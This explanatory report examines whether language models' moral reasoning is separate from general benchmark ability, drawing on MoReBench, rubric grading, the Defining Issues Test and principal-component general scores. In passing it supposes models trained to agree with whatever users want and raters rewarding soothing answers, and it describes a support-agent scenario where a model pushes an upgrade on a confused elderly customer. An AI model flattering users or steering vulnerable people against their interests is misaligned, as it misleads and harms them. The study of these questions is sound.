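# Moral reasoning in language models: is it a capability distinct from general benchmark performance?

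## What the question asks

Language models are the text-producing computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers compare these models mainly by their scores on tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. Less research covers how they handle moral questions, and researchers disagree about whether moral reasoning comes with general ability, so that the model with the best scores elsewhere is also the best moral reasoner, or is a separate capability that high scores in other subjects do not guarantee.

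### A dinner dilemma

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a test with 1,000 moral scenarios, gives an example of an everyday problem on which people might want an AI's advice. A friend has cooked a meal to show that they care, but the meal is unappealing, and the guest asks a chatbot, "Should I force myself to eat it?"

A good answer has several jobs to do. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the morally relevant facts, converting those facts into moral considerations, weighing the considerations against each other, and recommending an action that coheres with the weighing. ("LLM" is short for large language model.)

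The first step is to separate the relevant facts from irrelevant ones, such as the colour of the tablecloth. The friend went to some trouble out of affection and will probably notice an untouched plate. The word "unappealing" in the question is ambiguous, since it could mean that the guest dislikes aubergine or that the chicken is undercooked.

A fact becomes part of the argument only when the answer explains why it matters. The guest has reason to be grateful because the friend went to some trouble, and reason to be careful of the friend's feelings because the friend might notice. Honesty matters if the friend asks how the food tastes, and a guest who pretends to love the dish will probably be served it again. The guest's own discomfort also has some weight, and health would matter if the dish were undercooked chicken.

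The guest then has to weigh discomfort or a risk to health against the friend's feelings. If the dish is merely dull, the friend's feelings matter much more than a few minutes of discomfort, though the guest is hardly obliged to finish it or lie about it. If the dish is unsafe, health matters far more.

One recommendation that follows from this is to eat a modest helping, thank the friend for the trouble, and avoid praising the taste. If the chicken is raw, the guest should leave it and explain why. Other recommendations are defensible. Someone who thinks close friends owe each other candour might advise the guest to speak up at the table. But if an answer contains a long case for candour and then a recommendation to rave about the cooking, it fails at the last step, however good the earlier ones were.

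*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into five dimensions, four of which roughly match the steps above. The other is recognising gaps in the information, and a model that asked the guest "do you dislike it, or might it be off?" would do well on it. Kilov and colleagues also criticise many existing tests for using prepackaged scenarios that highlight the moral features in advance. Because such a test picks out the relevant facts for the model, a good score doesn't show whether the model could have found them itself.

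### Benchmarks and how researchers score them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets researchers compare models. AIME 25 has problems from an American school mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam has difficult questions from many academic fields. General benchmark performance is a model's overall standing on widely used tests like these. As of late 2026, no single score is a good measure of it, because models improve so quickly that a test that separated the best of them a year ago may no longer do so. Models that score well on one of these tests also tend to score well on the others. Statisticians call the dimension that accounts for most of this shared variation a general factor.

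A mathematics problem is easy to score because the answer is right or wrong. The dinner question has no answer key, and researchers often score questions like it with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. The philosophers who worked on *MoReBench* wrote at least 20 criteria for every scenario, with weights from −3 to +3. In one scenario, a research team is close to a Himalayan summit when Alex, its most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. The rubric assigns +3 to stating a clear conclusion about whether to push on or turn back, and −3 to recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague.

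The collection has more than 23,000 criteria, so human graders could not keep up with every new model. A second language model, called an LLM judge, decides whether a response meets each criterion. The judge can read either the final answer or the thinking trace, which is the text a reasoning model writes before it answers. Chiu and colleagues concentrate on the traces. For closed models such as OpenAI's GPT series, however, outsiders usually see a generated summary of the trace, so the judge may never see the reasoning itself.

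### Why good general scores invite the inference

Someone could reasonably expect a model that excels at mathematics and science to reason well about the dinner too, since close reading, keeping track of conditions and drawing a conclusion that follows help with all three. The strongest models are also impressive in conversation. The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes them as "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human", and recommends trying one on a personal dilemma as the best way to see this. That judgement is based on using the models, which can't show whether their moral reasoning correlates with general benchmark scores.

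Ordinary users may assume, without noticing, that a generally capable model is also good at moral reasoning. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, observed that scholars were quick to deny that language models have general intelligence, but that ordinary people might treat the models as if they had it and turn to them for medical, legal and moral advice. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in *MoReBench: Evaluating AI Moral Reasoning*, hold that a high score in mathematics or coding does not mean that a model can navigate a moral dilemma.

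### Knowledge, competence and disposition

Part of the disagreement comes from running several things together under the name of moral skill.

Moral knowledge is the easiest to separate. A model may be able to list gratitude, honesty and health as things that matter and still handle the dinner badly. Zhu and Lazar tested something close to this by asking models to write a rubric for a case, as the philosophers had done, instead of the open-ended analysis used in the original test. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote rubrics that captured 86.2% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics on 100 cases. Its open-ended analyses of the same cases scored 53.5% against the philosophers' rubrics. The model could produce most of the relevant considerations but left many of them out when it had to build an argument.

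Some of that gap probably doesn't reflect poor reasoning. A checklist encourages a complete answer, but a sensible reply to the dinner guest leaves things out, and Zhu and Lazar point out that an open-ended answer need not mention every consideration. How a tester presents a task to a model, which researchers call elicitation, can therefore change how much of an ability shows.

A harder distinction is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on a 2026 proposal for better moral tests, explains the distinction in UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, saying that "you can perform well but not understand."

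Two models might both tell the guest to eat a little and thank the friend, one because the friend took trouble and eating a little is only a small inconvenience, the other because thousands of etiquette columns in its training data give that advice. Nobody could tell the models apart from their answers to this question. If the guest adds that the sauce contains peanuts and that they are severely allergic, the first model changes its advice, but the second may still recommend a modest helping.

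The distinction between competence and performance comes from linguistics. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recount in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Noam Chomsky contrasted a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language with their use of it in concrete situations. We often explain people's good performance by their competence. Freire and colleagues think this inference is unsafe for language models, because a successful answer does not show that the model has the capacities that would normally ground a person's moral judgement. They also distinguish competence from moral agency (acting for moral reasons and bearing responsibility) and from moral status (whether anyone can wrong or harm the model). A model could have competence without the other two.

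A model's thinking trace can help us identify its reasons, but the trace is itself an output and doesn't show them directly. A model can write a persuasive paragraph about gratitude that had no influence on its recommendation, and a high rubric score for that paragraph is mainly evidence that the model is good at writing moral analysis. Zhu and Lazar, who are optimistic about the quality of models' reasoning, accept that their results do not settle whether the models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

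Researchers do not agree on what moral competence is. Kilov and colleagues define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) measure a form of it from behaviour alone, without any expert standard. Roughly, a model's choices should stay the same when only the wording of a case changes, and should respond in an orderly way when the stakes change. A model could make stable choices while acting on a principle that most people would reject. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, tests based on different definitions lead to different conclusions about what models can do. Of these definitions, only May's, which is responsiveness to the relevant considerations, requires more than acceptable or consistent behaviour.

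Finally, there is disposition, which is what a model tends to do rather than what it can do when asked. In one scenario from Libert and colleagues, the model acts as a support agent for a smart-home company that wants it to flag customers whose plan does not match their needs. The customer is elderly and confused, and has already declined an upgrade for lack of money. A model might write an excellent essay on the ethics of this case and then, as the agent, recommend the upgrade.

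Across three such scenarios and nine models, Libert and colleagues found that rewording alone could change how often a model chose a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. Success in one scenario did not predict success in another. These findings concern what models do in a role, and they are a strong reason not to rely on a model's good behaviour in a single trial. They do not show that the same models would be unable to analyse the cases if asked. Models can also be cautious but reason rather weakly. Handoko and colleagues report that models met over 80% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but fewer than half of those for integrating competing considerations.

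### Three meanings of "separate"

People who call moral reasoning a "separate" capability may be making any of three claims. All the numbers below are invented.

One claim is that general scores do not predict moral scores. Suppose five models score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on general tests and 64, 71, 62, 70 and 65, respectively, on a moral test. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.04, where 1 means they rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 means they have no linear relation. Someone who knew only the general scores could do little better than guess the average moral score for every model.

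Another claim is that moral reasoning fails in distinctive ways and therefore needs its own test. This could be true even if general scores predicted moral scores perfectly. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 on general tests and 55, 70 and 85 on a moral one, which gives a correlation of 1. A tester then adds an irrelevant sentence about the weather to 100 moral cases and 100 mathematics problems. Each model changes its recommendation in 30 of the moral cases but its answer in only 2 of the mathematics problems, a weakness that could not be seen in the general scores.

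The remaining claim is that developers can improve or damage a model's moral reasoning without changing its general ability. Suppose a model has a general score of 80 and a moral score of 60. Its developers train one copy on worked moral cases, which raises its moral score to 75. They train a second copy to agree with whatever the user seems to want, which lowers its moral score to 45. Both copies still have a general score of 80.

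Evidence for any one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Two abilities can predict each other well and still change independently. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, for example, but someone who takes up cycling can strengthen their legs without changing their arms much. A correlation near zero may only mean that the test is bad. If the LLM judge assigned scores at random, moral scores would correlate with nothing, but they wouldn't reflect a separate ability. A correlation can also be low because the models being compared are about equally able, which statisticians call range restriction. And a weakness specific to moral cases might disappear as models get better at everything, in which case it would need its own test but perhaps no special training.

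Handoko and colleagues call moral reasoning "a distinct capability" after finding negligible correlations between moral scores and benchmarks of mathematics and coding. Such correlations measure how well one score predicts another. Only an experiment that intervenes on a model, for example by changing its training, could show that its moral reasoning can change independently of its mathematical and coding ability.

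### What depends on the answer

Models are already used where these differences matter. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar describe their growing deployment both as moral advisers and as autonomous agents that make ethical decisions. A person can ignore an adviser's mistake, but an agent acts on its own conclusion, so its disposition matters as much as its reasoning. For high-stakes uses such as allocating organ transplants, May and his co-authors argue that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

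Suppose a hospital wants a model to help patients think through treatment decisions. If general benchmark scores predict moral reasoning well, the hospital can use public rankings to make a reasonable first shortlist. If they do not, or if moral reasoning has failures of its own, the hospital needs to test moral reasoning before it chooses a model. And if developers can damage moral reasoning without changing the general scores, the hospital has to repeat that test after every update to the model.

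## Arguments from theory for and against a separate moral capability

The hospital could skip the extra test if moral reasoning were just general reasoning applied to moral questions, and there is a good argument that it is.

### General reasoning with a moral subject

Ana has promised to help her brother move house on Saturday. That morning, a friend whose marriage has just ended calls and asks her to come over. Ana asks a chatbot what she should do.

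The chatbot has to read Ana's message closely enough to see that the brother is counting on her. It needs ordinary knowledge of the world to see why the facts matter: people make plans around promises, a hired van has to go back the same day, and the first weeks after a separation can be very hard. Then it has to weigh these considerations and advise her accordingly. Every step uses reading, world knowledge or inference, and developers improve all of these when they build a better general model. So a better general model should also give Ana better advice.

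A formal description of the task makes this argument easier to check. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli et al., 2025) describes how an AI could assist a person's own moral deliberation. The assistant starts from a description of the situation, q. A function R lists the possible responses, so for Ana, R(q) might contain keeping the promise, going to the friend, and splitting the day. A second function, F, assigns probable consequences to each action. A third, ψ, takes an abstract value v, such as loyalty, and works out what it requires in this situation, so ψ(q, v) might be "don't leave your brother to move alone". ψ doesn't always return an answer, because some values require nothing in particular in a given situation. Finally, the assistant compares the consequences of each action with these requirements.

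Most of this is not specifically moral. A program that plans delivery routes also lists options, predicts consequences and checks them against requirements. Only ψ looks distinctively moral. Even there, a defender of the general view can reply that knowing what loyalty requires is largely knowing how people talk about loyalty, which models learn from text.

Galatolo and colleagues found persistent weaknesses in open models, especially in abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most plausible explanation when the evidence isn't conclusive. Doctors use abduction to diagnose illness and programmers use it to find bugs, so this weakness could easily be a general one that also appears in moral cases.

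### When no further fact would help

The general view is least convincing at the weighing step. Suppose Ana knows all the relevant facts: her brother can hire a helper for £80 and will be a little hurt, and her friend is safe but will spend a miserable day alone. Two sensible people who know all this can give her different advice without either making a mistake. But if they get different answers to a sum, at least one of them has made a mistake, and a careful check will show where.

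General reasoning can still identify an option that Ana overlooked, such as helping with the heavy furniture and seeing her friend at four. It can also reveal inconsistency, for example if Ana would be furious with her brother for breaking the same promise to her for the same reason. Checks like these rule out bad weighings, but they usually leave more than one possibility.

A defender might say that how much weight each consideration deserves is also a kind of knowledge. Models are trained on an enormous number of human judgements about promises and friends in trouble, and a better model should be better at learning how thoughtful people balance them. This seems right for everyday cases. It is less convincing where thoughtful people disagree, because a model that predicts their judgements perfectly will predict a disagreement, which doesn't settle what to advise Ana.

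Other judgements also require weighing without a deciding fact, though, such as an editor's choice between two good manuscripts or a patient's choice between a longer life and milder side effects. If models were poor at weighing, they might be poor at all these kinds of judgement. General benchmarks would largely miss this weakness because their questions mostly have an answer key. Models could then do well on general benchmarks and still reason poorly about morality, even though the weakness wasn't specific to morality. The hospital would need its extra test either way, but a researcher who called the result a separate *moral* capability would be claiming too much.

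### Rewards that a program can check

One argument for separateness starts from how developers now train models to reason. A model writes many attempts at a problem, a program called a verifier checks each final answer, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Snoswell and colleagues point to the principle behind this training, which is that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, so a good verifier can help train a better model. They give DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, as an example of a model trained with verifiers.

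Training a model by rewarding answers that a program can check works well for mathematics, where the answer is a number, and for programming, where the code either passes its tests or fails. No program can check what someone should do in a moral dilemma. A developer can reward answers that human raters like, but raters may like an answer because it is soothing. If training mostly improves what it can reward, recent models' rapid gains in mathematics and coding may be much larger than their gains in moral reasoning.

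Researchers can test the argument. If it is right, models should improve more on checkable tasks than on moral ones as developers do more of this training.

It also has two weak points. First, training on mathematics may strengthen habits that help with any hard question, such as trying a second approach or rechecking a doubtful step. Training studies are a more direct test than theory of whether those habits carry over to moral questions. Second, the lack of a checker may be temporary. Snoswell and colleagues propose collecting many examples of good moral reasoning, training a verifier to recognise them, and using it to train models. Zhu and Lazar found that a small model wrote much better rubrics than analyses, which gives some reason to think this could work, since a rubric is most of what a checker needs. If it did work, the gap between mathematics and ethics would have come from what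 developers chose to reward, and they could close it.

MINT Lab goes further and describes moral reasoning as "a genuinely different cognitive task" from formal reasoning. It relies on a 2023 experiment by Ma and colleagues. Asking models to reason step by step lowered their accuracy on a set of moral questions by 4%, while asking them to consider counterfactual versions of each case raised it by 9 to 16%. This support is rather thin, because the models came before the kind of reasoning training described above and scientists also routinely think through counterfactuals.

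### Noticing what matters

A company asks an AI agent to draw up a rota that keeps overtime low. Among thousands of entries, the records show that one employee swaps out of every Friday evening shift and another takes unpaid leave whenever his daughter has a hospital appointment. Nobody has told the agent that these patterns matter. It could solve the scheduling problem perfectly and still assign the first employee to Friday evenings and the second to the days of his daughter's appointments.

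The agent in this example reasons correctly from the premises it has, but it never adopted the premises that would have led to a better rota. Snoswell and colleagues call the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation moral sensitivity. Like Kilov and colleagues, they object to prepackaged test cases, which they think do 99% of the work for the model. They also relate the point to an old philosophical distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. A model may know that religious observance matters to people and still not recognise it in a column of shift swaps.

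Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 evaluations from 2020 to 2025. They judged that only one gave models a raw stream of information to search for moral details, and that three tested whether models could tell when they needed to know more. So hardly any of that research could have shown whether models get better at noticing moral details or missing information as their general ability improves.

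Defenders of the general view can reply that auditors and code reviewers also have to spot the entry that matters among thousands that don't, and that long programming tasks already require models to do something similar. If someone asked the agent, "Could this rota be unfair to anyone?", it might immediately find both employees. In that case, it would already have had the ability to find them but not the disposition to look.

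Even so, this is probably a better argument for separateness than the one from training. A competition mathematics problem contains everything the solver needs and very little else, and the solver knows from the start that it is a mathematics problem. Moral problems often appear inside some other task, and even an agent that reasons well will not reason about a moral problem it fails to recognise.

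### A test for people

Psychologists had a version of this dispute about people, over the Defining Issues Test (DIT), long before it arose about models. James Rest and his colleagues developed the test from the work of Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg thought that people's moral thinking develops in stages, and he measured it by interviewing them about dilemmas and scoring their explanations. In the best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife.

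The DIT, first published in 1974, replaced the interview with a multiple-choice task. Participants read a dilemma and then a list of issues that might bear on it, and they rate and rank the issues by importance. According to Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, the issues correspond to three ways of thinking, which they call schemas:

- In the Personal Interests schema, what matters is who stands to gain or lose, and the affection between the people involved, such as Heinz's love for his wife.
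- In the Maintaining Norms schema, what matters is that everyone keeps to the law and to their role, because otherwise social order would break down.
- In the Postconventional schema, laws and conventions are tools for moral purposes. People can criticise and change them by appealing to ideals that they could justify to everyone affected.

Rest and his colleagues hold that these schemas develop in this order and that the later ones are philosophically better.

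The traditional score, the P index, measures how much importance a person gives to Postconventional issues. For each dilemma, the participant picks the four most important issues, which earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points in order of rank. Someone who ranks Postconventional issues first and third gets 4 + 2 = 6 of the 10 available points. The original test has six dilemmas, so 30 of the 60 points gives a P score of 50. Researchers relied on this index for more than 20 years, until Rest's group introduced a replacement, N2, which they found performed better.

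Kohlberg teased users of the DIT that it reminded him of alchemy, because it seemed to produce findings about moral thought from mere ratings. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *DIT2*, reply that interviews reveal less than they seem to, because people have poor access to their own mental processes and their explanations may have little to do with how they decide. A three-year-old follows many rules of grammar but can't state them, and similarly a person may recognise a good moral argument without being able to produce one.

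However, participants give low ratings to issues that make no sense to them, and Postconventional issues are the most abstract. A person with a poor vocabulary might therefore score low on the DIT because of the wording, whatever the quality of their moral thinking.

### Does it measure more than verbal ability?

The psychologist David Lykken raised the question of what would be left of the DIT once researchers allowed for verbal intelligence. The standard way to find out is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two things go together among people who are equal on a third. If r(D,O) is the correlation between the DIT and some outcome, r(D,V) that between the DIT and verbal ability, and r(V,O) that between verbal ability and the outcome, the partial correlation is

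(r(D,O) − r(D,V) × r(V,O)) ÷ √((1 − r(D,V)²) × (1 − r(V,O)²)).

In a hypothetical example, the DIT correlates at 0.40 with helpful behaviour, and verbal ability correlates at 0.50 with each of them. The partial correlation between the DIT and helpful behaviour, controlling for verbal ability, is (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.20, half the original correlation. If the original correlation had been 0.25, the partial correlation would have been zero, and the DIT would have added nothing to a prediction based on verbal ability.

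Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability*, took up Lykken's question in two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5% for intellectual ability. These adolescents scored higher on the Defining Issues Test (DIT) than both peers of average ability and college freshmen four or five years older. The researchers attributed the advantage to superior verbal ability and not to any of the other psychological variables they examined. The hypothesis that the DIT is distinct from ordinary measures of verbal ability "was not confirmed". Sanders and colleagues advised anyone who studies moral reasoning to measure verbal ability as well.

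That advice is sound regardless of the result, which has limits. Exceptionally gifted teenagers are an unusual group, and the schemas that the DIT is meant to distinguish are still developing at that age. A study of adults with very different amounts of education might find something different. Failing to confirm that two things are distinct also does not show that they are the same.

Thoma, Narvaez, Rest and Derryberry replied in 1999 with a review of more than 20 studies. Rest and colleagues report that the review concluded that DIT scores predict what a test of moral judgement should predict, beyond what verbal ability or general intelligence predicts. They use seven criteria for this, of which the most informative are as follows.

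| What the DIT should be related to | What Rest and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Education | Accounts for 30 to 50% of the variance in scores, from junior high school to PhD |
| Years at college | Large gains from first to final year (effect size 0.80, a dozen studies, 755 students) |
| Understanding of moral arguments | Correlations in the 0.60s |
| Courses in moral education | Effect size 0.41 for discussion of dilemmas, against 0.09 in comparison groups |
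| Helpful behaviour and good professional decisions | Statistically significant for 32 of 47 measures |
| Political attitudes | Correlations of 0.40 to 0.65 |

These figures alone don't show that the DIT measures something other than verbal ability. Educated people also tend to have larger vocabularies, so a disguised verbal test would probably show the same link with education. The case for distinctness depends on what remains after researchers allow for verbal ability. The moral education result is probably the most helpful of the six, because a course of discussions is unlikely to improve anyone's vocabulary much, although students may simply learn which issues sound principled.

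The two sides also asked somewhat different questions. Sanders and colleagues asked what explains the high moral scores of gifted adolescents, while Thoma and his co-authors asked whether moral scores predict anything after controlling for verbal ability. Verbal ability could explain much of the variation in DIT scores, and the remaining variation could still predict behaviour.

But the remainder may not be moral reasoning. Some critics regarded Kohlberg's scheme as political ideology presented as cognitive development, and correlations of 0.40 to 0.65 between DIT scores and political attitudes make that worry reasonable. Rest and colleagues reply that the DIT also predicts their criteria even after accounting for political attitudes. They developed the test, and three of them helped write the review, so independent confirmation would carry more weight. Eight years later, *Assessing the relationship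 among Defining Issues Test scores and crystallised and fluid intellectual indices* (Derryberry, Jones and colleagues, 2007) still described findings on the DIT and intelligence as mixed.

### What carries over to models

The most useful lesson from this dispute is that anyone who says a moral test measures something separate should measure general ability in the same participants and see what the moral score adds. The dispute also shows how easily a test of moral reasoning can partly measure reading ability.

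The findings themselves don't carry over to language models. Correlations among people reflect differences in schooling, age and upbringing, whereas models differ because companies make different decisions about data, size and training, and many models are closely related. Two abilities could therefore be correlated in people but not in models, or the reverse. Vocabulary also distinguishes people much better than it does current models, nearly all of which can read the DIT without difficulty. Several researchers have given the DIT to language models, but the test has been in use since 1974 and may well appear in the models' training data, along with commentary on how to score it.

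The DIT also covers only part of morality. Rest and colleagues say their approach suits what they call macromorality (laws, institutions and cooperation between strangers) better than micromorality (dealings with friends and family). Ana's Saturday is a matter of micromorality, so we could learn little from even a conclusive DIT result about the advice she needs.

### Grading without an answer key

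These arguments assume that someone can tell good moral reasoning from bad, but some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that a benchmark can. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that ethics cannot be benchmarked because there is no set of answers that everyone accepts as correct. If they are right, a high score shows only that the model agrees with whoever wrote the answer key.

The objection applies to much existing work. Of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compared models' judgements with a reference standard, often the opinions of paid online workers. They think ground truth is unattainable in most moral evaluation, because reasonable people can disagree on most problems of any complexity. Asking more people doesn't help, because different methods of combining their answers give different results.

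Combining graders' answers may produce an inconsistent ranking. Suppose three graders rank Ana's options. The first prefers keeping the promise, then visiting the friend, then splitting the day. The second prefers visiting, then splitting, then the promise. The third prefers splitting, then the promise, then visiting. By two votes to one, the graders prefer the promise to visiting, visiting to splitting, and splitting to the promise. Each grader is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so a model trained to agree with the majority would have no best answer to give.

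The usual reply is that graders can judge the reasoning without deciding on a single correct verdict. Two answers to Ana can both be good while recommending different things, and an answer can recommend something sensible for terrible reasons. Snoswell and colleagues would grade answers on reasonableness instead of agreement with an answer key. Reasonableness covers an answer's reasons, its consistency, and whether its verdict falls within an acceptable range.

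This reply answers much of the objection. Graders who disagree about what Ana should do can still agree, without an answer key, that a response overlooked the brother or that its advice contradicts its own argument.

It doesn't remove moral judgement from the grading, though. A grader who says that an answer overlooked the brother is assuming that he matters. Suppose a model argues, with perfect logic, that Ana owes her friend nothing because divorced people have only themselves to blame. A grader who marks this down is rejecting a moral premise, not correcting a logical error. Galatolo and colleagues notice a similar problem with assistants that work from the user's own principles: someone has to decide which principles are too monstrous to allow, and that is itself a moral judgement. Snoswell and colleagues allow for ground truth in extreme cases, so they too rely on some moral agreement.

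The reply therefore requires less agreement than an answer key would. People mainly need to agree on what is relevant and which views are unacceptable. That much agreement seems attainable, and researchers can check for it by having several experts grade the same answers independently.

Whether moral reasoning looks like a separate capability also depends on what testers grade. A tester could avoid nearly all moral controversy by grading only whether each step follows and whether the advice fits the argument. Those parts of moral reasoning most resemble mathematics, so scores would probably rise with general benchmark performance. Also grading which facts a model notices and how it weighs them gets closer to what might be distinctive about moral reasoning, but relies more on the graders' own moral views. If those scores don't track general ability, the reason could be a separate capability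 or a disagreement between the model and the graders about ethics.

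## Moral tests whose scores rise with general ability

Sanders and colleagues advised researchers who study moral reasoning in people to also measure verbal ability. For language models, the equivalent is general ability, which researchers first have to express as a single number for each model.

### Computing a general score

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses principal component analysis to combine benchmark scores into a measure of general ability. The method puts all the benchmarks on the same scale and then calculates a weight for each from the data. With a simple average, if scores ran from 10 to 90 on one benchmark and from 60 to 65 on another, the differences between models' averages would depend almost entirely on the first.

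Here is the procedure for five invented models and three invented benchmarks.

| Model | Maths | Science | Coding | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 10 | −2.0 |
| B | 35 | 40 | 20 | −1.6 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| D | 65 | 70 | 50 | 1.6 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 40 | 2.0 |

The first step is to standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The maths scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 21.2, so model E's 80 becomes (80 − 50) ÷ 21.2 = 1.41. Its science score also becomes 1.41, and its coding score becomes 0.71.

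Next, we find the weights that spread out the models' weighted total scores as much as possible. The squares of the weights must sum to 1, because otherwise we could increase the spread simply by using bigger weights. These weights are the first principal component. Here they are 0.59 for maths and 0.57 each for science and coding. Maths gets slightly more weight because it correlates at 0.9 with both science and coding, which correlate at only 0.8 with each other.

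The last step is to calculate each model's score on the component, which is the weighted sum of its standardised scores. For model E, that is 0.59 × 1.41 + 0.57 × 1.41 + 0.57 × 0.71, or about 2.0.

The general score captures 91% of the variation in the table, since its variance is 2.73 and the three standardised columns have a total variance of 3. If the benchmarks had been unrelated, it would have captured only about a third. A score of 0 means average for this group of models, so general scores from different groups are not comparable.

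Now suppose the five models score 55, 50, 62, 71 and 66 on a moral test. Ren and colleagues compare such scores with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models. From lowest to highest, the models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on general ability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on the moral test. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. For n models, the correlation is

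1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)),

which here is 1 − 24 ÷ 120 = 0.8. Because only the order counts, moral scores that all fell between 61 and 62 could produce the same 0.8. A high rank correlation therefore doesn't tell us whether the better models are much better or hardly better at all.

### One factor behind many benchmarks

Real benchmarks behave much like the invented ones. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) applied factor analysis to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, including AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam. Factor analysis is similar to principal component analysis but allows for variation specific to each benchmark. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

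Each benchmark's loading is its correlation with that factor, and the squared loading is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for. The loadings ran from 0.768 (59% of variance) for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.943 (89%) for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in people, the first component of a set of cognitive tests typically explains 40 to 60% of the variance. So a model's score on one benchmark probably predicts its other scores better than a person's score on one test would.

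None of the ten benchmarks tests moral reasoning, and a moral test might not load on the same factor. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, in which the solver works out the missing piece of a pattern. Abstract pattern-finding seems at least as close to general ability as ethics does, but scores on this test had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on general benchmarks. Ten models are too few to settle much, and the researchers had switched off reasoning for two of them on this test.

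A general factor also summarises correlations without explaining them. Krakauer separates two ideas that psychologists have long argued over: psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, and psychological *g*, a single capacity that would cause it. Language models could show the pattern for other reasons, such as their release dates. Later models tend to do better than earlier ones on most tests, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate in a sample that covers several years. A moral test would correlate with the others even if developers had improved moral answers through entirely separate work.

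Comparing models from the same period reduces the effect of time. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. This is roughly what we'd expect if training on checkable answers improved some abilities much faster than others. But the 64% comes from only four models, and with so few, the first component would usually explain well over half the variance even in random data. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to confirm the change.

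### Ability or size?

Another possible explanation for the correlation between test scores is model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and logic puzzles. One factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. Kearns argues that this factor largely reflects model size, because factor scores rose with the number of parameters (the values set during training) even though the analysis had no information about size. Controlling for parameter count reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

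These results support a weaker claim than the one Kearns makes. Parameter count explained less than half (47%) of the variation in the factor, and a correlation of 0.48 between tasks is still substantial. Kearns also fitted a statistical model that included size, in which the dominant factor was replaced by several smaller ones, the largest accounting for 41%. However, he got nearly the same factors from a version that left size out and only changed the shape of the curve linking ability to scores, so the change of curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, rather than the inclusion of size.

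Parameter count is a poor measure of scale, because developers can also scale up a model by training it on more text. In the rankings by Ren and colleagues, Llama-3 8B has a general score of 1.10, close to the 1.21 of Llama-2 70B, an older model with almost nine times as many parameters. Training compute, the total amount of calculation used in training, reflects both factors. It is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Among models that had not yet had chat training, Ren and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.965 between compute and general score. So Kearns is probably right that the general factor mostly tracks scale, if scale includes the amount of training.

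A larger training run exposes a model to more mathematics and more advice columns, novels and court reports. Its mathematics and moral scores could then rise together without either ability depending on the other, which makes correlations between the scores harder to interpret.

### A moral test that behaves like a general one

Ren and colleagues asked whether developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, a practice the researchers call safetywashing. They computed general scores for 26 chat models from 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The first principal component of the benchmark results explained 70.8% of the variance. They then calculated the rank correlation between the general scores and scores on many safety tests, including several moral ones.

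Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages, so 67.5% means 0.675. The average correlation between pairs of their general benchmarks was 67.5%, and they treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the math scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams that test much the same thing.

The main moral test in the study was ETHICS, a large collection of short items about everyday situations. In one part, the model judges whether the narrator of a brief story does something clearly wrong. For example, it should mark this invented item as wrong: "I saw my neighbour's parcel getting wet, so I took it inside and kept it." If the story ended with "and gave it to her that evening" instead, the correct answer would be "not wrong". In other parts, the model judges, for example, whether an excuse for not doing something is reasonable,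 or which of two events is more pleasant.

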